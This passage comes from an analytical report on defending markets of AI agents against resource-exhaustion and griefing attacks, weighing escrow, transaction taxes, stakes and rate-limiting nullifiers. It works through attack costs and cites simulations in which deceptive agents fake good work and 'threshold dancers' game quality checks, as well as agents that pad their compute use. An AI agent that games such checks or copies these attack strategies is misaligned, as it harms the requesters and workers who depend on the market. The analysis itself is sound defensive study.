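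Deposit-based payment is at an earlier stage. In x402 payment channels, a buyer deposits money once and spends it over many small purchases. Cantina audited a contract that takes these deposits, and the version it reviewed had a bug that made every deposit from a normal wallet fail.

### Money frozen in escrow

Escrow assures the worker that the requester has the money, but it also lets an attacker freeze that money. If a worker accepts a $20 job under ERC-8183 and does nothing, the requester's money and task slot stay locked until the deadline. At 5 per cent a year, a week's delay costs about two cents in lost return, which is trivial for a requester with plenty of capital. But five such jobs would lock up the whole budget of an agent with $100, which could then not hire anyone for a week.

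Subcontracting lets one stalled worker hold up more money. If the worker on a $20 job hires a second for $12, and the second hires a third for $7, a stall by the third holds up $39. A dispute can also tie up more than the job's price. Under the matching-bond rule of Tomašev and colleagues, if the worker's deposit is $10, a dispute over the $20 job ties up $40 until a panel rules. A requester could start one in bad faith to lock up an honest worker's money.

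The worker can lose far more than interest when the requester is also the verifier and lets the deadline pass. Say the worker spends $12 on tokens and delivers on time, but gets no response. After the refund, the requester has lost about two cents each in fees and carrying cost, so the amplification factor is 300. The requester may also have a usable copy of the work. Rejecting the work outright would have the same result sooner.

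An independent verifier removes the requester's veto but can itself be corrupt. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, describes four ways this could happen. A worker could bribe the verifier, one party could control both the worker and the verifier, an attacker could fill the verifier pool with Sybil identities, or an attacker could intercept the assignment of a verifier and insert their own.

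Mao and colleagues also grade the evidence for 12 types of attack. They separate direct support, meaning a confirmed incident, a demonstration or an experiment, from support that they derive from related work. Collusion to drain escrow is one of three types that they call more speculative. The two sources they list as direct support describe escrow protocols whose rules make the attack possible, but neither reports that anyone has carried it out. There may have been little money in escrow to steal, since Crapis and colleagues justified ERC-8183 by pointing to more than $3 million that agents had traded without escrow. Mao and colleagues note that this figure is unaudited.

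### Tasks claimed and abandoned

None of the 12 attack types in the survey involves claiming a task and abandoning it. But the cost of such an attack is easy to estimate in a market that gives each task to the first agent that claims it. The figures in the following example are invented.

A requester posts 40 tasks. A claim reserves a task for 24 hours and costs two cents in transaction fees, with no deposit. Each day of delay costs the requester 50 cents per task, perhaps because a rented machine sits idle. An attacker claims all 40 tasks for 80 cents and does no work, and the requester loses $20. The amplification factor is 25. In general, it is

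amplification factor = (cost of delay per hour × time limit in hours) ÷ cost of a claim

The number of tasks cancels out, so the attack is equally efficient against 40 tasks or 4,000. A limit of one claim per account would force the attacker to open 40 accounts to claim 40 tasks, which is a small obstacle where registration is nearly free. If a relay service pays the transaction fees, the attacker pays almost nothing.

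The market could shorten the time limit. If the attacker claims every task again as soon as it becomes free, the results for one day are:

| Time limit | Attacker's cost | Requester's loss | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | $0.80 | $20 | 25 |
| 6 hours | $3.20 | $20 | 6.25 |
| 1 hour | $19.20 | $20 | about 1 |

Honest workers would probably win some of the released tasks, so the requester's loss would also fall. But a one-hour limit rules out any task that takes an honest worker longer than an hour. A market could instead require evidence of progress after an hour, though someone would have to check it.

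Choosing workers by auction doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker that never intends to do the work can underbid honest workers, whose bids have to cover their costs.

### From one default to many

When a worker defaults, the market has to auction the task again. If the fifty workers from the earlier example each spend four cents rereading the specification, each new auction costs them $2, or $80 for all 40 abandoned tasks. With the $20 of delay, the losses total $100, which is 125 times the 80 cents the attack cost.

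A default can also cause other defaults. The replacement worker has less time left, and may drop or delay its other jobs to meet the deadline. Subcontractors of the first worker may lose their pay and abandon commitments of their own. If each default causes r further defaults on average, and r is below one, the expected total is

total defaults = initial defaults ÷ (1 − r)

With r at 0.5, the attacker's 40 defaults become 80, and with r at 0.8 they become 200. If r is 1 or more, the cascade continues until the market runs out of tasks or workers. Nobody has measured r in a real agent market. It should be higher when workers have little spare capacity, so an attack should do the most damage at busy times. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a milder instability, in which a task passes back and forth between workers who are barely qualified for it.

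They suggest several remedies but test none of them. One is a waiting period before bidding again. If it applies to the agent that defaulted, the attacker can switch to a new account. If it applies to the task, it slows the cascade but prolongs the delay the attacker wanted.

Another defense is a fee that rises each time a requester reassigns a task. Tomašev and colleagues don't specify who would pay it. If the requester pays, the fee punishes the victim. If the fee started at ten cents and doubled each time, five reassignments would cost the requester $3.10, while the attacker would spend ten cents on the five claims that caused them. A requester can also arrange a backup worker in advance, who takes over automatically if the first one misses a checkpoint. This avoids a new auction, but the backup will probably charge for staying available.

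The most direct penalty makes the defaulter pay the difference in price. If an attacker wins a task with a bid of $12 and the second auction ends at $19, it owes $7. This makes very low bids expensive, but an attacker that bids just under the going rate owes almost nothing, because the penalty covers the higher price but not the delay. An attacker with an empty wallet can also ignore the bill and open another account, unless the market took a deposit before assigning the task.

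## Would a tax on every transaction stop these attacks?

A transaction tax is probably the simplest way to raise an attacker's costs, because nobody has to decide who is honest. Sybil identities don't help the attacker, since a thousand posts cost the same whether they come from one account or a thousand.

### The economic case

The British economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that when an activity harms outsiders, the state should charge for the harm. A factory owner who must pay for the damage from smoke has a reason to produce less of it, and keeps operating only if the factory's output is worth more than the damage. In the 1970s the American economist James Tobin proposed a small tax on currency trades to slow short-term speculation. At 0.1 per cent, someone who exchanges $1,000 once a year pays $1, while someone who exchanges it on each of 250 working days pays $250.

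Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply both ideas to markets of AI agents. They would impose Pigouvian taxes on actions that use disproportionate computing resources, pollute shared information or add to systemic risk. They also suggest Tobin-style micro-taxes on interactions between agents. They argue that agents may spam one another with brute-force negotiation, constant polling of APIs and probes for weaknesses when an action costs almost nothing. They acknowledge that such taxes have downsides but don't discuss them.

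The worry about speed comes from financial markets. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues expect personal assistants to bargain at ever higher frequency, and they cite the 2010 "flash crash", which many researchers blame on automated trading. A tiny charge can discourage such frequent traffic. At a hundredth of a cent per call, an agent that polls a service every second pays $8.64 a day, while one that polls it twenty times a day pays a fifth of a cent.

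### What a flat tax removes

Let v be what an action is worth to an agent after its other costs, h the loss it causes others, and f the tax. The agent goes ahead if

v > f

The loss h doesn't appear in this condition, so a flat tax screens agents by willingness to pay, regardless of intent. Pigou's charge sets f equal to h for each action, so an agent goes ahead only if its gain exceeds the loss to everyone else. A flat tax would achieve the same only if every action caused the same loss.

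Take a tax of one cent, an honest task with a surplus of half a cent, and an attack that earns the attacker five cents by costing a victim fifty:

| Action | Worth to the agent | Loss to others | With a flat tax of $0.01 | With a charge equal to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest task | $0.005 | None | Disappears | Goes ahead |
| Attack | $0.05 | $0.50 | Goes ahead, with $0.04 profit | Disappears |

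A flat tax would have to be at least five cents to stop the attack, and it would also remove every honest task with a surplus smaller than the tax. There are probably many of these, since most x402 payments on Base are under ten cents and the surplus is usually only part of the price.

Some attackers don't need a profit, and a tax limits them only by using up their budget. In the earlier example, a requester pays two cents to post a worthless specification, and fifty workers lose $2.00 reading it. With $10 to spend, the attacker can post it 500 times and cost the workers $1,000. A one-cent tax cuts this to 333 posts and about $667. In general,

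amplification factor = loss per action ÷ (other costs per action + f)

so the tax lowers the factor from 100 to 67. Bringing it down to one would take a tax of $1.98 per post. That is a tenth of the price of a $20 job and about twenty times the price of a ten-cent job, and honest requesters would have to pay it too.

A tax on every interaction also falls on the victims. If each of the fifty workers pays a cent to submit a bid, their losses rise to $2.50 and the factor rises from 67 to 83. A percentage tax on payments would burden small jobs less, but a requester that never hires anyone would owe nothing.

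A market could spend the tax revenue on verification or on compensating victims, although compensation would invite false claims. The lasting loss is the honest work that the tax deters.

### Proof-of-work for email

Computer scientists had a similar argument about junk email. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should solve a puzzle for each message, which would take some time but produce an answer the recipient could check almost instantly. Someone writing to a few friends would hardly notice the delay, while a spammer would run out of computing time. This system, known as proof-of-work, is a flat tax on each message, charged in computing time instead of money.

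In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spammer's machine cost at most $1 a day to run. A spammer who charged a tenth of a cent per message and wanted $1 a day in profit would need to send 2,000 messages a day. To limit the machine to 2,000 messages, each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

An average honest machine sent about 60 messages a day, which would leave a 33-fold margin if all machines were equally fast. But spammers would buy fast machines while ordinary people kept their old ones. Even the best puzzles of the time took four times as long on the slowest machines as on the fastest, which cut the margin to about eightfold.

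The numbers were worse if spammers used other people's computers. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked machines and a target of one spam message for every hundred genuine ones. Meeting that target meant limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so the puzzle would need to take almost six minutes, which left a margin of about four.

A margin of four or eight might be enough if everyone sent the average amount, but email use is very uneven. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider:

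| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers hijack machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Margin above average honest use | About 8 | About 4 |
| Honest customers over the limit, by daily volume | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest customers over the limit, by hourly volume | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are higher because spammers' machines run 24 hours a day, while many people turn on a computer shortly before sending their messages. The calculation already exempted mailing lists, which made up about 40 per cent of genuine email. Laurie and Clayton considered systems that would excuse trusted senders from the puzzle, but expected them to be complex and fragile.

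A tax in money avoids the problem of slow computers, but an attacker who hijacks someone else's agent can still pay it from the owner's wallet. The tax also burdens legitimate heavy users, because a worker that bids on hundreds of tiny jobs may send as many messages as an attacker, with very little profit on each.

### A simulated tax

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tested a transaction tax on simulated agents. In its framework, SWARM, one agent proposes an interaction and another accepts or rejects it. SWARM then estimates the probability p that the interaction is beneficial, based on task progress, rework, penalties from verifiers and the other agent's engagement. Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over all accepted interactions, so a toxicity of 0.30 means that an accepted interaction has, on average, a 30 per cent chance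 of being harmful.

The tax experiment appears to have used three honest agents, two opportunistic ones, one deceptive one and one adversarial one, because its result at 10 per cent matches the paper's "strict governance" scenario, which has this mix. Opportunistic agents pursue immediate gain, deceptive agents fake the signs of good work, and adversarial agents try to do as much harm as possible. Each run lasted 20 epochs of 15 steps. Aiersilan and Savitt repeated it with five random seeds at each tax rate, and these are the averages:

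| Tax rate | Welfare | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 136.15 | 0.2936 |
| 5% | 121.05 | 0.2967 |
| 10% | 108.50 | 0.2996 |
| 15% | 98.74 | 0.3043 |
| 20% | 90.79 | 0.3067 |
| 30% | 72.40 | 0.3131 |

As the tax rate rose, welfare fell by 47 per cent and toxicity rose slightly. The total rise in toxicity exceeded the spread between seeds, but the differences between neighbouring tax rates did not. In a companion experiment, a 15 per cent tax reduced the number of interactions and lowered welfare from 165.1 to 140.0, but had no clear effect on toxicity.

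Part of the fall in welfare may be an accounting effect. The formula for an agent's payoff subtracts the tax, and no other term returns the revenue to anyone. If welfare is the sum of these payoffs, all the tax collected counts as a loss, even though a real market could spend the money.

The experiment is also weak evidence about deterrence, because the agents followed scripts. They paid the tax but couldn't change their strategy in response, so the adversarial agent couldn't decide, as a real attacker could, that an attack was no longer worthwhile.

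In another experiment in the paper, Aiersilan and Savitt charged agents for a share of the expected harm of each interaction, which is much closer to Pigou's idea than a flat tax. As the share rose from zero to 100 per cent, welfare fell from 262.14 to −67.51, while toxicity stayed at 0.3150, as one would expect of agents that cannot react to the charge. Welfare became negative partly because the design charges both sides of an interaction, so at the top rate they would pay for the same harm twice.

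In a separate simulation, agents could adjust the quality they required before accepting an interaction. Under the full charge for harm, adjusting the requirement reduced toxicity by 34 per cent and raised welfare by 137 per cent compared with keeping it fixed. Welfare also recovered substantially when agents could learn to do better work after a rejection. Charges may well work on agents that adapt, but these simulations tested the charge for harm, not the transaction tax.

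Adaptation can help attackers too. One scenario combined two honest agents and three cautious ones with three "threshold dancers", agents that aim for a quality score just high enough to avoid being frozen out of the market. It had the highest welfare of any scenario, 354.80, but also a high toxicity of 0.353. All five runs failed the paper's success criteria despite a 5 per cent tax throughout, which the dancers could pay.

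Another scenario, also with a 5 per cent tax, had four honest agents, two adversarial agents, and two that behaved well after a freeze until they regained access. After some early exploitation, the safety mechanisms shut the market down and no further interactions took place. An attacker trying to deny others use of the market would therefore have succeeded.

Aiersilan and Savitt's main conclusion about how governance affects welfare should be treated with some caution. They report that strict governance reduced welfare by 40 per cent compared with an ungoverned market, while toxicity was 0.300 in both. But the strict scenario also had an extra opportunistic agent, an adversarial agent and different payoffs. The same toxicity with worse agents could even count as a success. The tax experiment is easier to interpret because only the tax rate changed.

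None of the experiments measured resource exhaustion directly. Toxicity covers only accepted interactions, so it leaves out the tokens an agent spends reading and rejecting a worthless offer. SWARM can require agents to post a deposit, but none of the paper's five sweeps varied the deposit.

### Canada's charge per message

Canadian stock markets provide a real example of a charge on every interaction. On 1 April 2012, the Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC) began charging dealers partly by the number of messages they sent to the markets, including new orders and cancellations, to recover the cost of its technology. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Notice of Commission Approval* (2012) lists the fee model as approved by the regulators. According to IIROC, about 85 per cent of firms would pay less under the new market fee and 15 per cent would pay more.

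The fee mainly affected high-frequency traders, whose programs send and cancel orders rapidly. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, found that the number of trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30 per cent. A later study, *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019), found that messages from high-frequency traders fell by about 20 per cent. The two figures cover different traffic, but both indicate that even a fee meant only to recover costs can greatly reduce volume.

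Trading also became more expensive. Malinova and colleagues found that bid-ask spreads, the gap between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, widened by 9 per cent. Institutions that wanted to trade immediately paid more, while small investors did not. Spreads probably widened because many fast traders make their money by offering to buy and sell, and they have to update their offers constantly. Each update is a message, so the fee made it more expensive to keep offers competitive.

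Workers' bids are the closest equivalent of these quotes in an open task market. A tax on bids would probably mean fewer bids and higher prices for requesters, even if it also reduced spam. Canada's experience shows that some of the traffic a tax removes is useful, but it isn't evidence of whether a tax deters attackers, since the fee was not a response to an attack.

It can be hard to predict who will pay. A month after the change, Markets Media's *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate* reported a conference speaker saying that high-frequency traders were paying less than some had expected and dealers were paying more.

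### Trading bots on cheap blockchains

The best evidence for a charge comes from trading bots that look for price differences between exchanges on the same blockchain. On Base and similar networks, these bots can't see other people's transactions in advance, so they send transactions that check prices as they run and trade only if they find a profit. Most attempts find nothing, but every computer that maintains the ledger still has to process them. This has much the same effect as a resource exhaustion attack, although the bots are meant to make a profit.

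Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) reports that such bots used more than half the computing capacity on several networks and paid less than 10 per cent of the fees. On OP Mainnet, they used about 57 per cent of gas, the unit in which these networks measure computation, and paid about 9 per cent of fees. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base increased its capacity from 15 to 26 million gas per second, and bots took almost all of the increase. Flashbots is developing an auction system as an alternative to this kind of search, so it has an interest in reaching this conclusion. But *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, a separate study, found similarly heavy use by these bots in early 2025 on Base (51 per cent of gas) and OP Mainnet (55 per cent), though not on Arbitrum (7 per cent).

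Flashbots describes one successful trade that earned $0.12 and cost $0.02 in fees. The same bot made about 350 failed attempts for each success. If this trade was typical, the bot could afford at most

($0.12 − $0.02) ÷ 350 = $0.0003

for each failure. A flat tax of a thirtieth of a cent would have made it unprofitable, and ordinary users, who often pay around a cent per transaction without minding, would hardly have noticed. The margin that email lacked seems to exist here, because the bot needs so many attempts to earn so little.

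This bot may be an extreme case. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate of 6 to 12 per cent for such attempts, or roughly 7 to 16 failures per success. With the same gain per trade, the break-even charge would be between 0.6 and 1.4 cents, about what ordinary users pay. A flat tax would then have very little margin between deterring bots and burdening ordinary users.

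Base tried a charge in December 2025, when it set a minimum price for each unit of gas. It then raised the minimum in four steps. Wang and colleagues compared the gas used before and after each change:

| New minimum, in billionths of an ether per unit of gas | Change in bots' gas | Change in other gas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | −40% | +9% |
| 0.0005 | −55% | +19% |
| 0.001 | +104% | −6% |
| 0.002 | +48% | −6% |
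| 0.005 | −20% | −3% |

The bots' share of all gas fell from 27 per cent to about 10 per cent over the whole period, and was mostly below 10 per cent from March to June 2026. The two increases in the middle weaken the claim that the minimum price caused the decline. Wang and colleagues suggest that volatile prices may have created more trading opportunities then. There was no comparison network without the charge, so other causes could also have contributed to the overall fall. Still, the bots' use fell substantially while other use held up fairly well, which is what a useful charge should achieve.

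Their model explains why a charge reduces this traffic without ending it. New bots keep joining until the expected gain from an attempt equals its cost. When the network has spare capacity,

number of attempts = (total value of opportunities ÷ cost of one attempt) − 1

If each block of transactions contains opportunities worth $1 and an attempt costs one cent, there will be 99 attempts per block. There will be 49 if an attempt costs two cents, and 9 if it costs ten. Doubling the price removes roughly half of the attempts, as long as the opportunities stay the same.

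Arbitrum doubled its minimum price in January 2026, but the bots' gas use fell by only 23 per cent over the next 90 days. Other use fell by 16 per cent, so the bots' share fell only from 21.5 to 20.0 per cent. Three short-lived programs accounted for 45 per cent of the bots' gas in February, so a few operators can easily distort such a comparison. Arbitrum's experience therefore supports a charge much less strongly than Base's does.

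Base's charge also rises with the amount of gas a transaction uses, so it is not strictly a flat tax. One of the failed attempts that Flashbots examined used about 2.6 million gas, while a simple two-step trade can use as little as 200,000. At the same price per unit of gas, the failed attempt costs about 13 times as much. The charge falls most heavily on bots because they use the most computation, and nobody has to identify them first.

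### Ethereum's underpriced operations

A charge for computation protects a network only if the prices are right. Ethereum had charged for every operation from the start, but in 2016 some of the prices were far too low. *The Ethereum network is currently undergoing a DoS attack* (Wilcke, 2016) traced the first major attack to EXTCODESIZE, an operation that returns the size of a program stored on the blockchain. It cost just 20 gas, even though each computer on the network had to read the information from disk.

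On 22 September an attacker used this operation about 50,000 times per block. In *Transaction spam attack*, Buterin (2016) reported that blocks took 20 to 60 seconds to check and that the network produced them two to three times more slowly than usual. As an emergency measure, he asked the people who ran the network to cut block size to about a third. This limited the attacker but also reduced capacity for honest users.

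The attacker also exploited an operation that deletes a program and sends its remaining money to a chosen account. The deletion itself was free. According to *A Survey on Ethereum Systems Security* (2019), the attacker used it to create 19 million empty accounts at low cost. Every computer on the network had to store them, so the harm continued after the transactions ended.

The developers responded by changing the prices, aiming to match the price of each operation to the computation it required (Swende, 2016, *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes*). *EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016) raised the price of EXTCODESIZE from 20 to 700 gas. It also raised the price of deleting a program from nothing to 5,000 gas, plus 25,000 if this created a new account.

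*An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum* (2017) puts the new price of one EXTCODESIZE operation at about $0.0042, at August 2017 exchange rates. Running 50,000 of them would have cost about $6 before the change and $210 after it. They would also no longer have fitted into one block, because the recommended limit of 5.5 million gas per block allowed at most 7,857 of these operations. Creating 19 million empty accounts would have filled more than 100,000 blocks. Higher prices therefore worked partly by making the attack expensive and partly by limiting how much of it could fit into each block.

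They couldn't undo the damage. The Ethereum Foundation's *FAQ Upcoming Ethereum Hard Fork* (2016) announced that a second update would remove the empty accounts, and warned that delays might continue until this was done.

The new prices didn't stay right for long. By 2020 a block could hold 12.5 million gas, enough for about 17,900 EXTCODESIZE operations at 700 gas each. Buterin and Swende (2020), in *EIP-2929*, concluded that the earlier increases had been too small and proposed charging 2,600 gas for the first access to an account in each transaction. They expected this to cut the worst-case time to process a block to between 7 and 27 seconds. On a test network, the average transaction would have cost only 2.36 per cent more. Accurate pricing can thus make an attack much more expensive while adding little to the cost of ordinary transactions.

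Price changes can still hurt honest users. Buterin and Swende note that an earlier increase, in the Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-1884*, broke a few existing programs that relied on the old prices. Prices also need continued adjustment. In 2025, Silva found in *EVM resources and gas costs* that some operations were still too cheap and others too expensive.

### Charges that follow measured use

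Taxes work best when they rise with the resources an agent uses or the congestion it causes. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues give the example of agents that fill a shared database with repetitive text, making it slower and less accurate for everyone. The database could charge more for text that resembles what it already holds, so an entry that is 95 per cent redundant would cost much more than a new and verifiable one. They accept that repetition is sometimes useful and that other applications would need other ways to estimate the value of information. The database would also need a reliable way to check entries, since a language model can easily produce text that is new but worthless.

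A price can also adjust automatically. *EIP-8075* (Elowsson, D'Amato and Silva, 2025) proposes this for Ethereum's charge for new stored data, so that storage grows by about 250 mebibytes a day. Nobody would have to predict demand or tell attackers from honest users. But when congestion raises a price, everyone has to pay more. Flashbots found that constant demand from bots kept fees higher for ordinary users. An attacker with enough money could deliberately do the same to price out honest agents.

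The natural way to charge requesters in a task market would be by the length of a specification and the number of agents that read it. For the worthless post in the earlier example, the right charge would be about $2.00, the cost to its fifty readers. An honest requester whose specification took as much effort to read would owe the same amount. This is a fair price for the workers' time, but too much for a small job.

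Length is also a poor measure of the computation a text will cause. A market that charged by length would underprice decoy problems like those of Kumar and colleagues, as Ethereum underpriced EXTCODESIZE. Ethereum could correct its mistake because it has a fixed list of operations whose running times anyone can measure. A market for work described in ordinary language has no such list, and reading the same text may require much more computation from one worker than from another.

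Task slots are easier to price because time is easy to measure. In the earlier example of abandoned tasks, a claim costs two cents and each day of delay costs the requester 50 cents, so a flat tax would need to be 48 cents per claim to bring the amplification factor down to one. Rent of about two cents an hour would have almost the same effect on an attacker that holds a task for a full day, while an honest worker that finishes in three hours would pay about six cents. To be sure of payment, the market would have to collect the full day's rent in advance, but it could refund the unused part to workers that finish early, so the payment would work much like a deposit.

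## What does a stake add, and how large must it be?

A stake makes an agent's loss depend on its behavior. In the example of the 40 abandoned tasks, a tax of 48 cents per claim would bring the amplification factor down to one, but every honest worker would pay it too. A 48-cent stake that workers lose only if they miss the deadline costs the attacker just as much. An honest worker that finishes within a day gives up at most a day's return on 48 cents, which is less than a hundredth of a cent at 5 per cent a year. Even a worker that misses one deadline in fifty loses only about a cent per claim on average.

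This stake can be small because anyone can see that a deadline has passed. Breaches that are harder to detect need a larger one.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a breach gains the attacker g, and the market establishes it with probability p and then takes the stake s. The attacker's expected profit is g − p × s, so the breach doesn't pay if

s > g ÷ p

Sometimes the market can also recover the gain, for instance by refusing to release money from escrow. The attacker then keeps g only if it escapes. Its expected profit is (1 − p) × g − p × s, and the condition becomes

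s > g × (1 − p) ÷ p

For a gain of $100, the stake must exceed:

| Chance of detection | Attacker keeps the gain | Market recovers the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $125 | $25 |
| 0.05 | $2,000 | $1,900 |

Recovering the gain makes a big difference when the market detects most breaches, but almost none when it detects one in twenty. *Automated Penalty Institutions on Staked Blockchain Networks* (Alston, Bugge and Lehr, 2025) traces the economic study of penalties back to Adam Smith. It also cites Gary Becker's 1968 mathematical analysis and later work in law and economics on how large a penalty should be for a given chance of detection.

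The condition assumes that each stake covers one breach at a time. If a worker could hold ten tasks under a single $125 stake and cheat on all of them at once, it would gain $1,000 and lose at most $125. A market therefore needs a separate stake for each open task, or a single stake that grows with the number of open tasks.

It also assumes that the market knows roughly what a breach is worth to the attacker. For a griefer that wants to damage a competitor, g could be almost anything. The market can instead choose a stake that limits the amplification factor:

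amplification factor = loss caused to others ÷ (other costs + p × s)

The worthless specification in the earlier example costs fifty workers $2.00 in total and the attacker two cents. To bring the factor down to one, the stake would have to be about $2.48 if the market detects 80 per cent of such posts, and $39.60 if it detects 5 per cent.

### Attacks that break no rule

An attacker that commits no slashable breach gets its stake back and pays only the carrying cost:

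carrying cost = stake × annual return forgone × time locked in years

Locking up a $10 stake for an hour costs the attacker about $0.0001 in interest at 10 per cent a year. A one-cent tax would cost almost 90 times as much. To match the tax, the market would have to lock up $876 for an hour, or $10 for more than three and a half days.

The stake limits how many claims an attacker can hold at once. With $1,000 and a stake of $10 per claim, an attacker can hold 100. But if each claim lasts an hour, the attacker can reuse the same money to make 2,400 claims a day, at a total carrying cost of 27 cents. A one-cent tax on each claim would cost the attacker $24 for the same 2,400 claims.

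The same applies to requesters that post worthless specifications. Suppose each post requires a $10 stake, which the requester gets back after an hour. An attacker with $10 to stake can post 24 times a day, for 48 cents in transaction fees and about a quarter of a cent in carrying cost. The workers lose $48, so the amplification factor is still about 99. Without the stake requirement, the attacker could spend the same $10 on fees for 500 posts within minutes. The stake slows the attack and gives the market time to respond, but it barely changes how much workers lose per dollar the attacker spends.

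Locking the stake for longer slows the attacker further and makes the market more likely to find a breach while it still holds the money. But Alston and colleagues point out that while a stake locked for too short a time doesn't deter, one locked for too long works like an entry fee, because money returned in the distant future is worth little today whatever the agent does.

### Why overuse is hard to prove

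Blockchain networks mostly slash for acts that leave clear evidence. Alston and colleagues studied the 100 largest networks by market value and a few others, and sorted the penalties into those for harmful acts, such as signing two competing blocks, and those for failing to take part, such as being offline. On Ethereum, the computers that maintain the ledger lose stake if they sign two conflicting statements. The two signatures are the proof, so nobody has to work out whether the cause was an attack or a software fault. Alston and colleagues argue that these networks couldn't reliably tell the difference.

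Heavy use of compute leaves no such evidence. A worker that uses a million tokens may be padding its bill, but it may also have a hard problem or have read a decoy that someone else planted. A limit based on past use doesn't reliably distinguish these cases. Chen and colleagues started from the 95th percentile of honest runs when setting token allowances, and about one honest run in twenty used more than that.

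Slashing at that level would hit mostly honest workers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tasks are hostile and all 100 exceed the limit, as do 495 (5 per cent) of the 9,900 honest tasks. The market would slash 595 stakes, 83 per cent of them from honest workers.

Checking the result doesn't help much either, because a wasteful worker can return the same answer as a frugal one. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, propose rules and smart contracts for a blockchain economy of agents, and estimate how often different checks would catch an agent that manipulates its resource use. They put the chance near zero for checking the output automatically and for comparing several agents' results. A human reviewer who also examines resource use might catch 20 to 40 per cent of cases, which would require a stake of 2.5 to 5 times the gain. With no chance of detection, g ÷ p has no finite value, so they conclude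 that no stake is large enough. For these attacks, they recommend rate limits and monitoring of payment flows.

### Declared limits

If a market sets a numerical limit before the work starts, it can count use instead of judging whether it was excessive. In AgentCity, an agent may make at most 40 tool calls per task, and a task may generate at most 120 messages. People can change these defaults, but agents can't. If an agent goes over, the contract freezes the task until a person reviews it, and the reviewer may still want to know why the agent exceeded the limit.

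A limit on calls has to be high enough for hard tasks, so an attacker can still waste any number of calls up to that limit. A market could reduce this problem by letting each worker declare its own limit when it bids. A worker that expects a long job could ask for 200 calls, and the requester could decide whether the job justifies them.

The parties also need a meter they both trust. The Gateway that Chen and colleagues describe counts a worker's tokens, but the worker's own operator runs it, so its readings would be poor evidence for a requester that suspects the worker. An attacker with several accounts can also split its usage among them. The market therefore has to count usage reliably without trusting either party, and make each extra account cost something.

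### Rate-limiting nullifiers

A rate-limiting nullifier (RLN) is a cryptographic method that lets members of a group stay anonymous as long as they respect a limit. A member that exceeds the limit reveals its secret key, and anyone with the key can take the member's stake. The project's documentation, Rate-Limiting Nullifier, suggests using it to enforce one vote per election or one chat message per second, or to protect web caches from denial-of-service attacks.

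The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point doesn't. To join, a member chooses a secret key, deposits a stake and adds a scrambled form of the key, called a hash, to a list of members. Each message it sends must include one point on a line:

y = key + slope × x

The value of x comes from the message text, and the slope comes from the key, the current time period (called an epoch) and a counter. The member also attaches a zero-knowledge proof that they are on the list, that the point is correct and that the counter is below the limit. The proof does not reveal the data behind these claims.

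Suppose the key is 7 and the slope is 3, though real keys are far too large to guess. A message with x = 2 reveals y = 13, which fits many different lines. If the member uses the same line for another message, with x = 5, it reveals y = 22. Anyone can then calculate the slope as (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3, and the key as 13 − 3 × 2 = 7.

Rate-Limiting Nullifier's *Technical side of RLN* explains how the counter allows more than one message per epoch. With a limit of ten, the counter runs from 0 to 9, and each value produces a different line. An eleventh message must reuse a value, which puts a second point on one of the lines. Each message also carries a tag calculated from its line's slope, so a repeated tag immediately identifies the two messages to combine.

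It is then about as easy to prove that someone broke the limit as to prove that they signed two conflicting statements. In a task market, the method could limit how many specifications a requester posts, or how many bids and claims a worker makes. According to the documentation, a larger stake can allow a higher limit. Vac's *rln v1*, a specification of the method, says that the stake also helps keep Sybil identities out of the group, since every extra account needs its own stake.

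An attacker can still use its full allowance without losing its stake. If a $10 stake allows ten posts a day, an attacker posting 500 worthless specifications a day must lock up $500. At 10 per cent annual interest, that costs it 14 cents a day, plus $10 in transaction fees, while the workers lose $1,000. The method limits the damage that attackers with little capital can do, but it doesn't make an attack expensive for one with $500 to spare.

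The penalty may also be smaller than the stake. According to PSE's *Rate-Limiting Nullifier (RLN)*, an explanation by an Ethereum research team, honest members can withdraw their stake, but someone else will take a spammer's stake before the spammer can withdraw it. An independent security review, yAudit's *Rate Limiting Nullifier (RLN) Review* (2023), found that because members are anonymous, a spammer can use a second account to slash itself and lose only the fees. In the deterrence condition, s would then be the fees instead of the stake. yAudit recommended a different incentive for slashing, and the developers acknowledged the problem. One solution would be to destroy part of every slashed stake, so that a spammer that slashes itself loses more than the fees.

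yAudit also objected that the penalty is the same whether a member exceeds the limit by one message or by a thousand. The developers replied that the network can slash an offender as soon as it exceeds the limit. That holds if the evidence spreads faster than the messages. In a task market, fifty workers might each receive a different post from the same attacker, and would have to compare tags before they started reading.

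Honest agents can also break the limit by accident. *Collaborative Rate Limiting Nullifier Signaling* (Gürel, Şen and Yayla, 2026) points out that the standard method ties each membership to a single secret key. An operator that runs several copies of an agent under one key would have to coordinate their counters. If two copies used the same counter value for different messages, they would reveal the key and the operator would lose the stake.

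At least one blockchain, Status Network, combines such a quota with a charge. It gives users some free transactions in each epoch and charges fees for any more, according to *Rate-Limiting Nullifiers for Gasless Sequencer Admission in Ethereum Layer-2 Rollups* (Şen, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026). Users who cheat on the free quota lose non-transferable reputation tokens.

### Prepaid limits for model calls

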